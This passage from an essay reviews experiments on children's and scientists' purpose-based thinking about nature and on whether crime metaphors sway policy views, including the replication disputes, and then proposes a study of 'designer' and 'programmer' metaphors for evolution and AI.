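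The researchers read the book to 28 children aged 5 and 6 and 33 children aged 7 and 8. Before and after the reading, they asked each child ten questions about why a species had changed, using different imaginary animals to see whether the children could apply the idea to new cases. A child got credit for understanding natural selection only if she explained the change in terms of which animals survived and never suggested that an animal had acquired the useful trait during its life.

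| | Before the book | After, about pilosas | Three months later, about a new animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5 and 6 | 11% | 54% | 43% |
| Ages 7 and 8 | 42% | 90% | 87% |

Only 44 of the 61 children came back after three months, so the last column describes a smaller group.

In a second experiment with 32 other children, the change took many generations, and the book said explicitly that animals' needs don't cause their inherited traits to change during their lives. The share who understood rose from 0% to 82% among the younger children and from 37% to 100% among the older ones. The odds of a child scoring at a higher level than before rose about 40-fold in both age groups. This figure is very uncertain because each group had only 16 children. For the older children, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 270.

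These are large improvements from a book that takes ten minutes to read, and they show that young children can learn natural selection without talk of purposes. But Kelemen and colleagues didn't compare the book with a version that said the pilosas needed thin trunks, or that nature gave them thin trunks, so we can't tell whether leaving out such talk helped. The children may have learned so much because the book explained every step in order, and the other version might have worked just as well.

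### The purposes readers already see

Readers may think about nature in terms of purposes even if a text doesn't encourage it. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston looked for this habit in physical scientists, who had good reason to avoid it. They asked scientists at leading American universities to judge whether explanations of natural phenomena were true or false. Some explanations wrongly relied on a purpose, such as the claim that rain falls so that plants can grow. Some scientists had to answer quickly, while others could take as long as they liked.

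The scientists who had to hurry accepted more of the false explanations. They still did well on the control questions, so they weren't just guessing. Scientists accepted fewer false explanations overall than undergraduates or other adults their age, but no fewer than humanities scholars. The researchers conclude that education reduces purpose-based thinking without removing it, and that training in science has no extra effect.

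Hurried readers might also have accepted the sentences because they were partly true. Rain does help plants grow, and someone with little time may notice that and miss the claim that rain falls for that purpose. Either way, a quick reader of "evolution designed the eye" may not consider which sense of "designed" the writer meant. But the experiment varied the time people had, not the metaphors they read, so it can't show how much a metaphor adds.

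University students think in similar ways about the body. In *Undergraduate students' perception of cardiorespiratory physiology during exercise*, more than 58% of the thinking in every group was purpose-based, including about 60% among students who had taken physiology. The study compared existing groups and was not an experiment, so the students who chose physiology may have differed from the others to begin with. Purpose-based answers also aren't always wrong. A student who says the heart beats faster in exercise to supply the muscles may also know which nerves and hormones make it do so.

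If the habit is so persistent, banning certain words may not get rid of it. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* compares such a ban to the prohibition of drugs and predicts that purpose-based thinking would return in a worse form. It recommends teaching students when each way of thinking is appropriate. Kelemen's storybook doesn't contradict this, because it left out purposes without forbidding the children to think of them.

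### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments on crime give a better idea of how much one metaphor can influence people. Earlier research had shown that people reason differently about electricity depending on whether they picture it as flowing water or a moving crowd. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) examined whether metaphors also affect what people think a city should do about crime.

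The researchers wrote a short report about rising crime in Addison, an imaginary city. Some readers saw a version that called crime a beast, and others saw one that called it a virus. The researchers expected "beast" to suggest catching and caging criminals and "virus" to suggest treating causes such as poverty. The last two columns of the table show how many readers chose police and punishment over social reform.

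| Readers | What varied | Question | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | The metaphor, in several phrases | What should the city do? | 74% | 56% |
| 253 | One word in the first sentence | What should the city do? | 71% | 54% |
| 236 | A word that readers had to find a synonym for before reading a report without it | What should the city do? | 64% | 65% |
| 178 | One word in the first sentence | Which issue would you investigate? | 40% | 22% |
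| 172 | One word in the last sentence | Which issue would you investigate? | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, merely thinking about beasts or viruses had no effect. The words "beast" and "virus" also had no effect when they came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. If this is right, "Evolution is a designer" would influence readers more at the start of a chapter than at the end.

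When the researchers asked readers which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% in the first experiment named the metaphor. Most named the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. So we can't find out whether "designer" misleads people just by asking them.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the original report contained other phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that fit both the beast and the virus metaphors. They wrote a version without these phrases and added a neutral version in which crime was described as a "problem". Readers ranked five measures, such as more street patrols or better schools.

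Their first three experiments had about 250 people each and found no effect of the metaphor. Experiments that size had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026 people. In that one, 53% of those who read "beast" put police and punishment first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem".

In the two experiments that also asked for opinions beforehand, readers moved towards favouring police and punishment whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime has this effect. However, the earlier question was about the country's ten biggest cities and the later one was about a city where crime was soaring, so the difference between the questions may explain the shift.

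Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes, more as reform than as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, 35 people had earlier rated these programmes 59 on average. In 2014, 242 people rated them 37. When they counted the programmes as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect of the metaphor in Steen's fourth experiment and in their own new experiment with 526 people. They found it again in another experiment with 521 people, who chose only between street patrols and changes to education.

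The last of these is the best evidence in their favour because it left out the disputed measure. Changing how answers are counted after someone has reported no effect makes it easier to find one, even when there is a good reason for the change. They also objected that "problem" isn't a neutral substitute because it may be less vivid than "beast" or "virus". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why "beast" and "virus" had the same effect under Steen and colleagues' way of counting.

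Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 115 German speakers, nearly all of them students. Again, more of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement. But this result excludes the 26% of participants who proposed enforcement and reform equally, and it is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the expected direction. When Christmann and Göhring included everyone, as the original procedure required, the difference was no longer significant.

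A single metaphor therefore probably has little effect, if any, on opinions about crime. Even in the first experiment, most people in both groups recommended enforcement. The effect of "designer" or "programmer" could be smaller for readers who already know how selection works, or larger for those who tend to see purposes in nature, since they may readily accept a word that implies one.

### How to test "designer" and "programmer"

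None of these experiments described evolution as a "designer" or "programmer", or included questions about AI. They therefore can't settle Pigliucci and Boudry's claim that machine metaphors harm science teaching, or show whether a metaphor for evolution changes what people believe about machine learning.

In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and found that these helped predict how much people trusted it. Surveys like this one show a correlation, so they can't establish whether the metaphors affect trust. A human-like metaphor might make people trust AI, but people who already trust it might also prefer such metaphors, or using a chatbot every day might encourage both.

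A better test would assign readers at random to different versions of a passage about how bats evolved sonar. One version would call evolution a designer in its first sentence, another would call it a programmer, and a third would say only that bats with better sonar left more offspring. Half the readers of each version would also get an explanation of variation, inheritance and selection. Everyone would then judge the same statements about two subjects:

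- **Evolution:** whether anything planned the sonar before it existed, and whether every feature of a bat must have a use.
- **AI:** whether engineers choose each of a model's parameters, whether they can explain what each one does, and whether a trained model must want whatever its training rewarded.

All five statements are false, so the researchers could decide how to score them before seeing any answers and avoid a dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch. They would need a little over 100 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the first crime experiment, and about 460 per group for a gap half that size.

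If "designer" led to more mistakes about bats but not about AI, writers would have reason to avoid it in biology but little reason to think it confuses people about machine learning. If it led to more mistakes about both, the metaphor for evolution would also be affecting what people believe about AI. If the mistakes disappeared among readers who got the explanation of selection, writers could keep the metaphor as long as they included such an explanation.
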